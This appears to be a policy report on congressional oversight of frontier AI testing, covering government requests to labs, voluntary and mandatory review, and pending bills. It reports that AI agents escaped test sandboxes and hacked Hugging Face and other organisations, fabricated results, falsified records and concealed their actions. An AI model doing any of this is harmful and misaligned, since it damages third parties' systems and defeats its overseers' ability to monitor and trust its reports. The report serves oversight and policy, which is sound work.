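The Anthropic restriction produced a letter that journalists could obtain, but the NSA's request about cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret, has left no public document. On December 3, 2026, some weeks after the request, the New York Times reported that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the companies were to confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the NSA.

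On December 6, Axios also reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. Intelligence officials feared that China could steal the work. It was unclear whether all the companies had paused.

OpenAI and Anthropic issued a joint statement on December 5. In the version Anthropic (2026) published, the companies say that while testing unreleased models, they separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and promptly told the government. They say they consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when", restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They do not mention a request to pause. They cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing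 legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That argument is hard to reconcile with a full pause, but the companies may have accepted part of the request.

The request may well have been sensible. The companies had approached the government themselves, and VandeHei praised the cooperation as "smart, proactive thinking". But Congress cannot judge the request without knowing who made it, what the companies agreed to and when the arrangement ends. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, responded to the joint statement by reminding the companies of the September accord, in which, he wrote, they had committed to act responsibly. The accord covers companies' internal controls and gives officials no say over research, so he was relying on a voluntary pledge for something its four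 promises do not include.

Companies also know what officials can do if they decline. In the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, questioned whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of companies that ignored the path in Trump's order, and that the companies now knew it. About a week earlier, the White House had said that release decisions were entirely up to the companies. Both statements can be legally accurate, but a company that remembers Anthropic's 18 days will find a request hard to refuse.

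There may be more such cases. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He did not name the models or his sources. A committee could test the report by asking the NSA how many models have been affected.

### Documents to demand

The June 18 letter from Representatives Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, both Democrats, and Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, is a good starting point. They sent Lutnick 12 questions and asked for answers by June 26 (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked when officials first raised concerns with Anthropic, whether officials had asked the company to act voluntarily, and whether other available models had the same abilities. But they mostly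 asked the department to explain itself. A committee should ask for documents written at the time, because a later explanation can leave out inconvenient facts.

| Document | Who should have it | What it would settle |
|---|---|---|
| Lutnick's letters of June 12 and 26, with the annex, the June 30 withdrawal, and any similar letter to another AI developer | Commerce Department | The exact terms, and whether Anthropic was the only target |
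| Amazon's report as officials received it, with the messages that came with it | Commerce Department, White House | Who raised the alarm and what they claimed |
| Every government test of Fable 5, with its date | CAISI | Whether testers shared the concern before June 12 |
| Messages with Anthropic from June 9 to June 12 | Commerce Department, White House, Anthropic | Whether the company refused to fix the flaw, as Sacks said |
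| The legal analysis behind treating remote use as an export | Commerce Department | Whether the bureau has dropped its earlier advice |
| Anthropic's commitments before June 30 | Commerce Department, Anthropic | What the government obtained in return for lifting the controls |
| The request to OpenAI about GPT-5.6 and the list of companies that received it first | OSTP, National Cyber Director, OpenAI | Whether officials approved the companies or only saw their names |
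| The request about cryptography research, the companies' replies and any end date | NSA, OpenAI, Anthropic | Whether a pause is in force, and for how long |

Officials may resist handing over the legal analysis on the grounds that it is privileged advice, so a committee should also ask the narrower question of whether the department still stands by its 2009, 2011 and 2014 opinions.

Overseeing informal requests needs a different approach, because an agency may truthfully answer that it has no document. The Federal Records Act requires agencies to keep adequate records of their decisions, and officials who do government business on a personal account must copy or forward the messages to an official one within 20 days. A committee can therefore ask for call logs, calendar entries and notes as well as letters. If none exist, it should ask the official for a written account of the conversation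 and the company for its own notes. A friendly subpoena would help a company that worries about confidentiality. Staff should compare the two accounts mainly to see whether anyone mentioned export controls, government contracts or another penalty.

The NSA will probably want to discuss the cryptography request in a closed session of the Intelligence or Armed Services committees. The mathematics may justify a closed session, but the date of the request, the name of the official who made it and the law that official relied on probably do not. Lutnick signed the Anthropic letters, so Senate Banking can ask him for them on December 17.

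## Judging whether voluntary submission is enough

In June 2026, officials who wanted to cut off access to Anthropic's models had to use export law because the voluntary scheme gave them no power to do so. That does not by itself make voluntary submission a failure, since its purpose is to let the government learn about a dangerous model in time to act. A committee also needs to find out afterwards whether the government acted.

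The Congressional Research Service noted that Trump's June order could leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria for covered models are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. Judging whether voluntary submission is enough also requires answering four other questions.

| Question | What a good answer looks like |
|---|---|
| Who takes part? | Every developer whose model could do serious harm, including newcomers and reluctant firms |
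| When does access begin? | Before the model can do damage, including inside the company, and early enough to fix problems |
| Which risks do testers look for? | Hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and models that act outside their instructions |
| How deep is the access? | Testers can run the model without its safeguards and read the records of what it did |
| How independent is the tester? | Neither the developer nor a politician can choose the findings |
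| Who learns the result? | Whoever has to act on it, the committees that oversee them, and the public in summary |
| What follows a bad result? | A named person must decide whether to fix, delay or withdraw the model, and the company can appeal |

A very poor answer to one question can outweigh good answers to the others. Deep access to models does little good if nobody submits the one that causes the harm, which is roughly what happened in the summer of 2026.

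### Three companies' incidents

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

| Developer | Scale | Delay before the company noticed | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 1,200 agents in contact with one another, of which about 700 attacked Hugging Face | First warning signs in May, security alert on July 19 | Hugging Face announced an intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI admitted its part on July 21 |
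| Anthropic | Six test runs out of 141,006, affecting three organisations | Earliest incidents in April, found on July 24 | Anthropic announced it on July 30 |
| Meta | One model and one unnamed company | Not public | The Information reported it, and Meta confirmed it |

Roughly 700 OpenAI agents (copies of a model that work through tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, according to a review by two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, described in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). People had believed that only one or two agents carried out the attack, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

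OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unauthorised message to May 12, during a training run. An OpenAI team saw some of this activity in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know what it meant. The agents got into Hugging Face's systems between July 10 and July 13. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, nearly ten weeks after the first message, and the company connected the two events the next day.

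OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic found that its models had got into real systems in about one in 23,500 runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). An outside tester who sampled a few hundred runs would almost certainly have missed all six of those runs. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

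Meta's case became public when The Information reported that the company's Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached another company and altered its internal systems, and Meta then confirmed an incident, according to the Reuters report in Shepparton News, *Meta's AI model hacked another company during testing*. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, noted that Meta's announcement came a day after it launched its first coding agent. Meta blamed a mistake by Irregular, an outside testing firm that had also worked on Anthropic's evaluations, so a problem at one contractor affected two of the largest developers.

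Government testers have had trouble too. On August 4, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model had internet access by design.

METR has counted 44 cases in which leading companies' agents escaped from tests, fabricated results or did things their users had not wanted, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. These cases presumably vary a lot in seriousness, and the count includes only those that somebody noticed and disclosed.

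### Who takes part, and when access begins

Voluntary submission does best at securing participation, at least among the largest American companies. In May, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reported that every major American frontier laboratory was taking part, although Meta had yet to sign an agreement. Developers of open-weight models reportedly fall outside the voluntary framework.

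A company also decides separately whether to share each model with each tester, as the British institute found in September. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving the institute early access, which it had never done before. The institute's director told a parliamentary committee chair that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their next models with the institute until American agencies had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. The institute had not lost all early access, since it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. But CAISI's access also depends on each company's consent, which the company could withdraw just as quickly.

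The scheme's worst weakness is timing. According to METR, about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Executive Order 14409 sets the early-access period by counting back from a planned release to trusted partners, so the period never starts for a model with no planned release. OpenAI could have shown the model to CAISI, but no law required it to.

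The other 5% or so were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. Government staff had worked with OpenAI before GPT-5.6 launched on July 9, but Sol still took part in the attack on July 11. This doesn't prove that the government's review failed, because OpenAI had switched off some of the public version's filters for the tests. But a short review could miss the most dangerous behaviour if testers run each copy separately, because METR found that the agents together reached milestones that none of them could have reached alone.

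The September accord has better timing than either testing arrangement because it applies during training, but the government would learn of a problem only if the company chose to share it.

### What testers look for and how much they can see

The voluntary framework measures models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). A benchmark of this kind doesn't show what a model will do when nobody has asked it to hack, which was the problem in July. OpenAI's research model would probably have scored very high on a hacking test, but officials would have learned little from the score about whether the model would attack a company unrelated to its task. To find that out, testers have to watch a model over long runs, ideally on tasks it can't solve. OpenAI traced 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed during the incident to a group of 198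 that none of its models had ever solved.

CAISI's tests also cover biological and chemical weapons, which are missing from the June order's definition of a covered model. That gap already matters in practice. According to CBS News, Anthropic reported in September that it had shut down several possible attempts by scientists to use Claude for research that could have led to biological weapons.

CAISI gets versions of models with reduced safeguards, which is more than most outsiders see. It is not known what the NSA gets, because the framework is secret. The METR review shows how much can depend on the depth of access. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI and began with about 285 records of agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the reviewers pointed out gaps, the company invited them back twice,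 for six days in all, and gave them a much broader set. They ended up with about 1,300 records, including the agents' raw reasoning, and they say the added access greatly strengthened the report.

OpenAI also limited the review to the period from June 26 to July 13 and excluded the earlier incidents in training, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and its plans for fixing the problems. A committee should therefore not treat the review as a finding about how well OpenAI responded.

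### Who judges, who hears and what happens next

METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of the company's models, worth roughly $400,000. In a footnote, the reviewers admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in the future affected their judgment calls while drafting and negotiating redactions. They stand by their conclusions. The admission is to their credit, and every tester who depends on being invited back faces the same problem.

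The accord lets each company pick its own auditor. Its text, quoted at length in ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, calls for an "independent external auditor or evaluator" but does not define independence. Government testers do not depend on developers for business, but they answer to officials who have already told CAISI to pause its public reports. Before the June order, Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review run by intelligence officials and shaped by industry would not be independent either. She added that most of the researchers who can evaluate frontier models work for the companies building them, which limits the choice of testers under any system.

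Very few people see the results of a review because nobody has to publish it. METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed METR to publish 30 and asked it to paraphrase others, to protect intellectual property. Congress had no better access than the public, and on July 31, ten days after OpenAI's announcement, members wrote to Sam Altman to ask for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026).

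None of the arrangements specifies what happens after a bad result. In September, according to Sanger, OpenAI stopped work on a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it showed high levels of what the company calls deception, meaning that it covered up its own actions. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls on Anthropic. OpenAI's decision depended on the company's own restraint, and the Commerce Department's depended on an official's reading of a law written for other purposes. A cautious company and a confident official will often make the right decision, but neither had a standard to follow.

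### How companies kept the 2023 pledges

The September accord is too new to judge, since its first deadline is December 31, but its predecessor, President Biden's 2023 commitments, has been evaluated. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 companies that signed those commitments. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

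The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only that July. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero on this measure, including Meta and Nvidia, which have signed the new accord.

These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that guards its weights well but says nothing about it gets a zero, even though there are sensible reasons to say nothing. Some of the promises also made little sense for firms that mostly don't build models. The study cannot show whether the pledge changed what companies did.

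Even so, two findings bear on model testing. First, the six highest scorers were the members of the Frontier Model Forum, and four of them now have agreements with CAISI. Voluntary commitments seem to work best on companies already inclined to keep them. Second, the White House created no way to monitor the promises or report progress to the public, and the researchers had to decide for themselves what counted as keeping them. They recommend that future pledges be precise, tailored to each company and publicly verifiable, for example through a report after six months.

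The 2023 text was also narrow in scope. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limited its model-specific promises to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". A company could therefore exclude a new model that only matched its rivals' without breaking its promises. For the companies that signed in September 2023, the test instead compared each new model with the company's own best.

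### The case for keeping it voluntary, and the replies

Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, defends the voluntary approach on grounds of speed. According to MeriTalk, he told a telecommunications conference in September that the administration wanted to avoid a "top-down regulatory regime" that applied uniformly across the industry and could slow innovation. He wanted the systems people depend on to get the best technology "as quickly as possible", since AI is exposing security holes that owners have neglected for decades. Speed is a good reason not to make companies wait for approval, but a weaker reason not to require them to submit their models, because they already accept up to 30 days of testing and a legal duty on the same terms would add no time.

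Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also worries about slowness but draws the opposite conclusion. In June he wrote that binding rules should come now because Congress can take years to act while AI advances quickly (Turan, 2026, *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models*). He wants mandatory tests and a legal power to block or reverse a release, modeled on aviation regulation. These rules would bind his own company, though a large company can bear the cost of compliance more easily than a small one.

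Voluntary submission may also encourage cooperation, since companies may tell a partner things they would not tell an inspector. There is evidence for this. OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily told the government about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, and OpenAI gave METR far more than it had first offered. After the government reviewed Astra, Altman said that working closely with the American and British institutes would become more important as models improve. Lawyers who expect penalties might well advise companies to be less open.

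But a legal duty can coexist with goodwill. The Federal Aviation Administration must certify a new aircraft type before airlines can fly it, and pilots still report their own mistakes confidentially to a NASA-run programme. The harder problem for the argument for relying on goodwill is that cooperation was incomplete when the news was embarrassing, as when Meta's incident reached the public through unnamed sources.

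Secrecy is the administration's most plausible unstated reason for keeping submission voluntary. Outside testers do attract attackers. In May 2026, hackers began a sustained campaign to get METR's internal data, and in a separate incident someone stole one of its access keys, according to METR (2026). These attacks are a strong reason to protect test results and be careful about who holds them, but not to make submission optional, because Congress could require companies to submit models to a classified process and keep every score secret.

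House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium would cost America its edge in the competition with China, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Hardly anyone who wants mandatory testing is asking for a moratorium, so his objection mostly applies to a different proposal. A stronger version of his argument is that an American law would burden American developers and miss Chinese ones. But CAISI can download open-weight models without anyone's permission, as it did with GLM-5.2. The remaining gap is closed foreign models that run on foreign servers, which voluntary submission also misses.

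The most serious objection to mandatory submission is that it could create a licensing bottleneck. The Cato Institute likes the accord because companies can choose their auditors without a government licence, and because audits may find a flawed process before anyone gets hurt. Senator Ted Cruz objected on September 29 to a bill that would require early access, saying it gave too much authority to a new safety board and the Commerce Department, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). He would prefer a role for "independent judges".

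Whether a bottleneck forms depends on what Congress enacts. It could require developers to submit models, require them to wait for test results, or give the government power to forbid release. Only the last two can delay a product. With CAISI's present staff, a requirement to wait could easily create a queue. Developers would not have to queue if they only had to submit their models and could release them on a fixed date, even if testing was unfinished.

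Trump argues that the government needs no new power. On September 14 he wrote that it already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. Two weeks later, asked why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he said, "Because they're outstanding people." Earlier that day, Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, spoke on the Senate floor for a bill that would set mandatory standards, and asked whether senators trusted companies heading for the largest share offerings in history to regulate themselves instead of maximising profit for shareholders. OpenAI's decision to drop GPT-6.1 Astra counts somewhat against Schatz, but it is one decision by one company, and outsiders know about it because OpenAI announced it.

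### The case for a legal duty, and the answers to it

Representative Don Beyer, who co-chairs the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, criticised the June order on the day Trump signed it. He said it still let companies release powerful models "without undergoing meaningful evaluation or review" and gave no clear guidance on dealing with threats that testers identified, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. The second criticism has held up better than the first, because six months later officials still have not published any procedure for a model that does badly. The big companies do seem to submit their models, but it is hard to tell whether the reviews are meaningful because the rules are not public.

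Representative Josh Gottheimer wants government reviews to be mandatory, partly because outside organisations lack the clearances to do them. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledges, says the speed of progress makes it "even clearer" that the federal government must act again. Supporters of the accord can fairly answer that Buchanan's remedy, Biden's executive order, was revoked in a day. But that is a reason to pass a statute rather than issue another order, since Trump's order could be revoked just as easily.

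Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for every frontier developer, told the Associated Press in December that oversight gets harder as models become more powerful, because people find it harder to understand why the models act as they do. The METR review supports her point but also raises doubt about whether compulsory audits would solve the problem. There was so much material that the reviewers had to hand much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. They also estimate that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records. Skilled reviewers struggled this much even with a willing host, so a legal requirement to hire an auditor will not by itself produce a reliable audit.

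Some Republicans also want more than the present arrangement. Senator Josh Hawley said it was "good" that the administration was doing some testing informally, but he wanted "a little more process around it". By the end of September he was calling for mandatory testing before release. Senator Thom Tillis thought the industry should write the first rules and Congress could then make some of them law.

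The broadest statement came in a September 15 letter to Speaker Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries. Beyer led the letter, and seven Democrats and three Republicans, including Jay Obernolte, signed it. According to MeriTalk, they cited the METR review's figures and the disclosures by Anthropic and Meta, and urged the House to advance legislation on AI oversight, security and transparency. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reported that they also noted OpenAI had not known for roughly a week that its models had hacked Hugging Face. They wrote that Congress "cannot rely on what are clearly risky testing protocols and self-selected public reporting". The House then recessed through the midterm elections.

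The phrase "self-selected public reporting" describes the central problem, but the letter is easy to misuse. The summer's incidents happened while companies were testing their models, so they are weak evidence for a rule that only requires more tests before release. Such a rule would not have covered OpenAI's research model or changed Irregular's test environment. The incidents are much better evidence for three rules named by the signers of an August 7 letter about Meta, published by the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026): federal testing standards, requirements to contain models during tests, and duties to disclose what goes wrong.

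### What better terms could fix and what needs a law

Officials and companies could improve most of the arrangements without Congress. The table takes the seven questions in order.

| Question | What better voluntary terms could do | What only a law could do |
|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Invite open-weight developers and publish how to apply | Reach a developer that refuses or drops out |
| When access begins | Set a minimum number of days and include models that companies use only internally | Make a company reveal an internal model it would rather not show |
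| Which risks | Add biological and chemical weapons, and behaviour outside instructions | Keep those risks on the list when a new President would drop them |
| Depth of access | Agree a standard list of what testers receive | Let investigators demand records after an incident |
| Independence | Let auditors publish without the company's edits | Protect a testing agency from orders to withhold its findings |
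| Who learns the result | Publish the number of models tested and a short summary of each test | Require reports of incidents to the government and Congress by a deadline |
| What follows | Name the official and the executive who must respond to a warning | Stop or reverse a release, with a right of appeal |

The items in the middle column would take few resources, and officials could write many of them into the voluntary framework within weeks, starting with the three recommendations in the pledge study. If the administration will not even publish the framework, there is reason to doubt that it will improve the terms unprompted, and a committee can ask for each item by name.

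Voluntary submission is weakest when a company refuses to take part or has bad news to report. A company loses nothing by disclosing a good test result, but if it discloses that its model has broken into someone else's network, it faces lawsuits, lost customers and perhaps a falling share price. If it stays silent, the victims may not know enough to complain. Anthropic disclosed its incidents anyway, after a search that no one had required. A voluntary scheme can't make other companies do the same, and the cases that matter most to an overseer are those where a company chooses not to cooperate.

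A statute could also restrain officials. The Cato Institute, which favours the voluntary approach, complains that the accord leaves companies unsure when, how and on what grounds the government may intervene. That uncertainty hurt Anthropic in June. Only Congress can write limits that the Commerce Department must obey and let companies appeal to a judge or another independent official, so a company could want a law even if it expects to pass every test.

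Some of the gaps would remain even if a law required submission. Testers would still need enough people and would still lack a settled method for predicting what hundreds of agents will do together. The British institute's experience with Mythos 5 also shows a risk in requiring submission. If every frontier model had to go to government laboratories with its safeguards removed, a model could reach the internet from more places, and the laboratories would need to meet the same containment rules as the companies.

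## Writing model review into law

Officials now settle the terms of model testing in private. If Congress made testing compulsory, members would have to write those terms themselves, including which models the law covers and what officials must tell Congress.

Oversight has led to laws about secret government work before. In 1975 and 1976, a Senate committee led by Senator Frank Church investigated the intelligence agencies and found that the NSA had collected Americans' international telegrams for decades. In 1978, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which generally requires a court order before the government wiretaps people in the United States for intelligence purposes.

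### From a finding to a bill

Staff first establish what officials can't or won't do under the present arrangement, and the chair puts the evidence into a hearing record. Congress's drafting lawyers turn a proposal into text, which the committee amends and votes on at a meeting called a markup. After that, a bill often has its best chance of becoming law as part of a larger one that Congress has to pass. Lau and colleagues report that in November, members were trying to attach limits on chip exports to the annual defence bill. Members could do the same with a requirement that the NSA test models.

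The drafter's choice of agency also affects which committees get the bill. The House sent the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Department scheme, to Energy and Commerce and to Science, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). MeriTalk reports that a bill relying on the NSA went to Energy and Commerce and to Intelligence. Energy and Commerce got both, but the Science Committee knows CAISI best. If Science finds a flaw in CAISI's tests, its staff will have to take that finding to the committee writing the law.

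### Six proposals

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft runs to nearly 270 pages and would establish CAISI in law, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. On July 23 they introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Obernolte's office describes the bill as part of the same framework (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Neither the draft nor the bill would require the government to test a model before release.

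Two other bills would make model review mandatory. Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on November 10, which would assign the reviews to the NSA. Gottheimer said in June that companies such as Anthropic cooperate but "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026). In the Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the bill's compulsory testing programme in the Energy Department.

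Don Beyer's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would make developers publish information about their models. On July 23, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026).

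| Proposal and status | Which models or developers | Who checks, and when | Can officials stop a model? | What Congress gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act: discussion draft, June 4, 2026 | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Licensed private auditors; no compulsory government test | No emergency power; fines and court orders | A yearly report from CAISI |
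| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925): introduced July 23, 2026, and sent to committee; Trahan is rewriting it | The same computing threshold, with heavier duties by revenue and AI spending | Licensed private verifiers, at least every six months for the largest developers | Yes, if the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" | Each emergency order within three days, and reports twice a year |
| American AI Security Act: introduced November 10, 2026, and sent to committee | "Covered foundation models", under Commerce Department rules | The NSA, before release and after substantial changes | Yes, unless the government misses its deadline | Press accounts mention no reporting duty |
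| AI Risk Evaluation Act: proposed in 2025 | Developers above a computing threshold | The Energy Department, before deployment | Yes, release depends on compliance | The Energy Department would draft a plan for permanent oversight |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094): introduced and sent to committee March 26, 2026 | Models with risky abilities, 10 million monthly users or downloads, or more than 10²⁶ operations; fully open-source models exempt | No one tests; developers disclose and the Federal Trade Commission enforces | No | One report, within a year |
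| AI Kill Switch Act: introduced July 23, 2026 | Systems that cost over $100 million in computing, if the operator earned at least $500 million from them | No review before release | Yes, after an incident | A report after each order |

None of these proposals has become law, and every introduced bill lapses when this Congress ends on January 3. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills and could borrow from one another when they do. Politico reported that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. According to Lau and colleagues, her new version would expand incident reporting and add audits of AI systems that help build their successors.

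### What a drafter has to decide

A computing threshold is easy to apply because a developer knows roughly how much computing a training run will use before it starts, but it is a poor guide to danger because developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of less computing. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses the usual remedy, which is for Congress to let an agency write and update the detailed definition. Under the FRONTIER Act, the official in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the law could not reach a smaller model that turned out to be dangerous. Beyer's bill would also cover models based on what they can do or how many people use them.

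The choice of reviewer depends on what the review is for. The NSA knows hacking and can handle classified information, but it would need help with pathogens. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, but developers might find it an odd place to submit a coding model. The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on private verifiers that the Commerce Department would license. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* favours this approach because it draws on the industry's specialists and lets officials step in only when a catastrophe is imminent.

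The FRONTIER Act would address some of the weaknesses of letting companies choose their own auditors. A verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit it first. The verifier would also have to show that it is independent of the industry. But the developer would still choose the verifier, and could release a model without the verifier's approval.

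The timing of a review matters most for models that a company uses only internally, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The NSA's review under the American AI Security Act would begin before a release, so it would probably miss a model with no planned release. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use. Large developers would normally send the government a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, and all frontier developers would have to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours of learning enough to believe one had happened.

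If Anthropic's three incidents counted under the 72-hour rule, the government would have heard of them by July 27, three days before the public. The bill covers "loss of control" but does not define it. *Congress moves at tech pace* interprets the term to include any model that breaks out of its test environment. OpenAI's case is harder, because one of its teams saw warning signs in late May and managers did not understand them until July. If the team's knowledge had been enough to start the 72 hours, officials could have learned of the problem about six weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face. A drafter should specify whose knowledge starts the 72 hours.

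Evaluators could also review internal models by working inside the company. In September, Dario Amodei proposed that every leading developer give a team of outsiders "ongoing, employee-like access", and Sam Altman quickly committed to the same, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. Congress could require this access by law and leave the evaluators free to report to the government.

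The Kill Switch Act's definition of an incident may not cover the attack that made the bill timely. Lieu and Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, but the text is dated July 13. The bill would let Homeland Security act only after an incident "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The summer's attacks began in cybersecurity tests, so the companies could argue that the bill did not apply. Officials could reply that a model is no longer in a test once it enters someone else's network. The sponsors could resolve the question by adding one sentence.

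Congress also has to choose the penalty for developers that refuse review or get a bad result. A ban on release is the obvious penalty. In May, Americans for Responsible Innovation urged a milder one, asking the administration to deny government contracts to companies whose models fail a review, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. That would work on companies that sell to the Pentagon, but a developer with mostly foreign or consumer business could ignore it.

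### The American AI Security Act on a calendar

Suppose the American AI Security Act is in force, the Commerce Department has finished its rules, and a developer submits a model on March 1, 2027. If the review period starts that day, the review runs as follows.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The developer gives the NSA access to the model, with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans |
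| March 31 | The first 30 days end, and the NSA either reports or takes its single extension |
| April 30 | The extension ends |
| May 1 | If the government has not completed the review, the developer may release the model |

The developer generally has to make any changes the NSA recommends before releasing the model, but only if the NSA finishes its review by the April 30 deadline. If the NSA finishes a day later, the developer may already have released the model.

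Without the rule, officials could keep a model off the market by not deciding, and they would not have to defend a refusal. The rule also gives the NSA a reason to hire enough testers. Congress uses similar defaults elsewhere. For example, companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually 30 days, and may then go ahead if no one has moved to stop them.

The hardest reviews are the most likely to run late. A model that behaves strangely over long tasks takes longer to understand than one that fails a simple test, so the rule would allow it to be released before its review is finished. A developer could also answer the NSA's questions slowly and wait until May.

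A drafter can reduce these risks without giving up the deadline. The statute could pause the clock while the NSA waits for information it has requested in writing, with a limit on the total pause. A judge could grant a short extension if the NSA showed specific evidence of danger. The statute could also require the NSA to tell its oversight committees within a day or two of missing a deadline, so that members learn about it in time to respond.

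The text also has to settle two other details. If the developer changes the model on April 10 to fix a flaw the NSA found, the change might count as a "substantial modification" and start a new 30 days. And if the NSA and the developer disagree about whether the developer has carried out a recommendation, someone else has to decide, or the negotiation could outlast the review.

The Kill Switch Act has the opposite default from Gottheimer's bill. A company could ask Homeland Security to reconsider a shutdown order, but the request would count as refused if the department did not answer within five days. This default suits a model that has already caused harm, because delay hurts the company, while the default in Gottheimer's bill suits a model that has not yet done anything. Using either default in the other situation would be a mistake.

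### Objections to compulsory review

The government may not have enough reviewers, though the size of the NSA's testing team is not public. If Congress made review compulsory without increasing budgets, developers could wait 60 days without their models being tested. Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, about nine times its 2026 budget, and let it charge fees. Their FRONTIER Act does not include such a sum. The bill allows fees to cover the cost of registering developers, and it creates the office of Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security only in its list of definitions.

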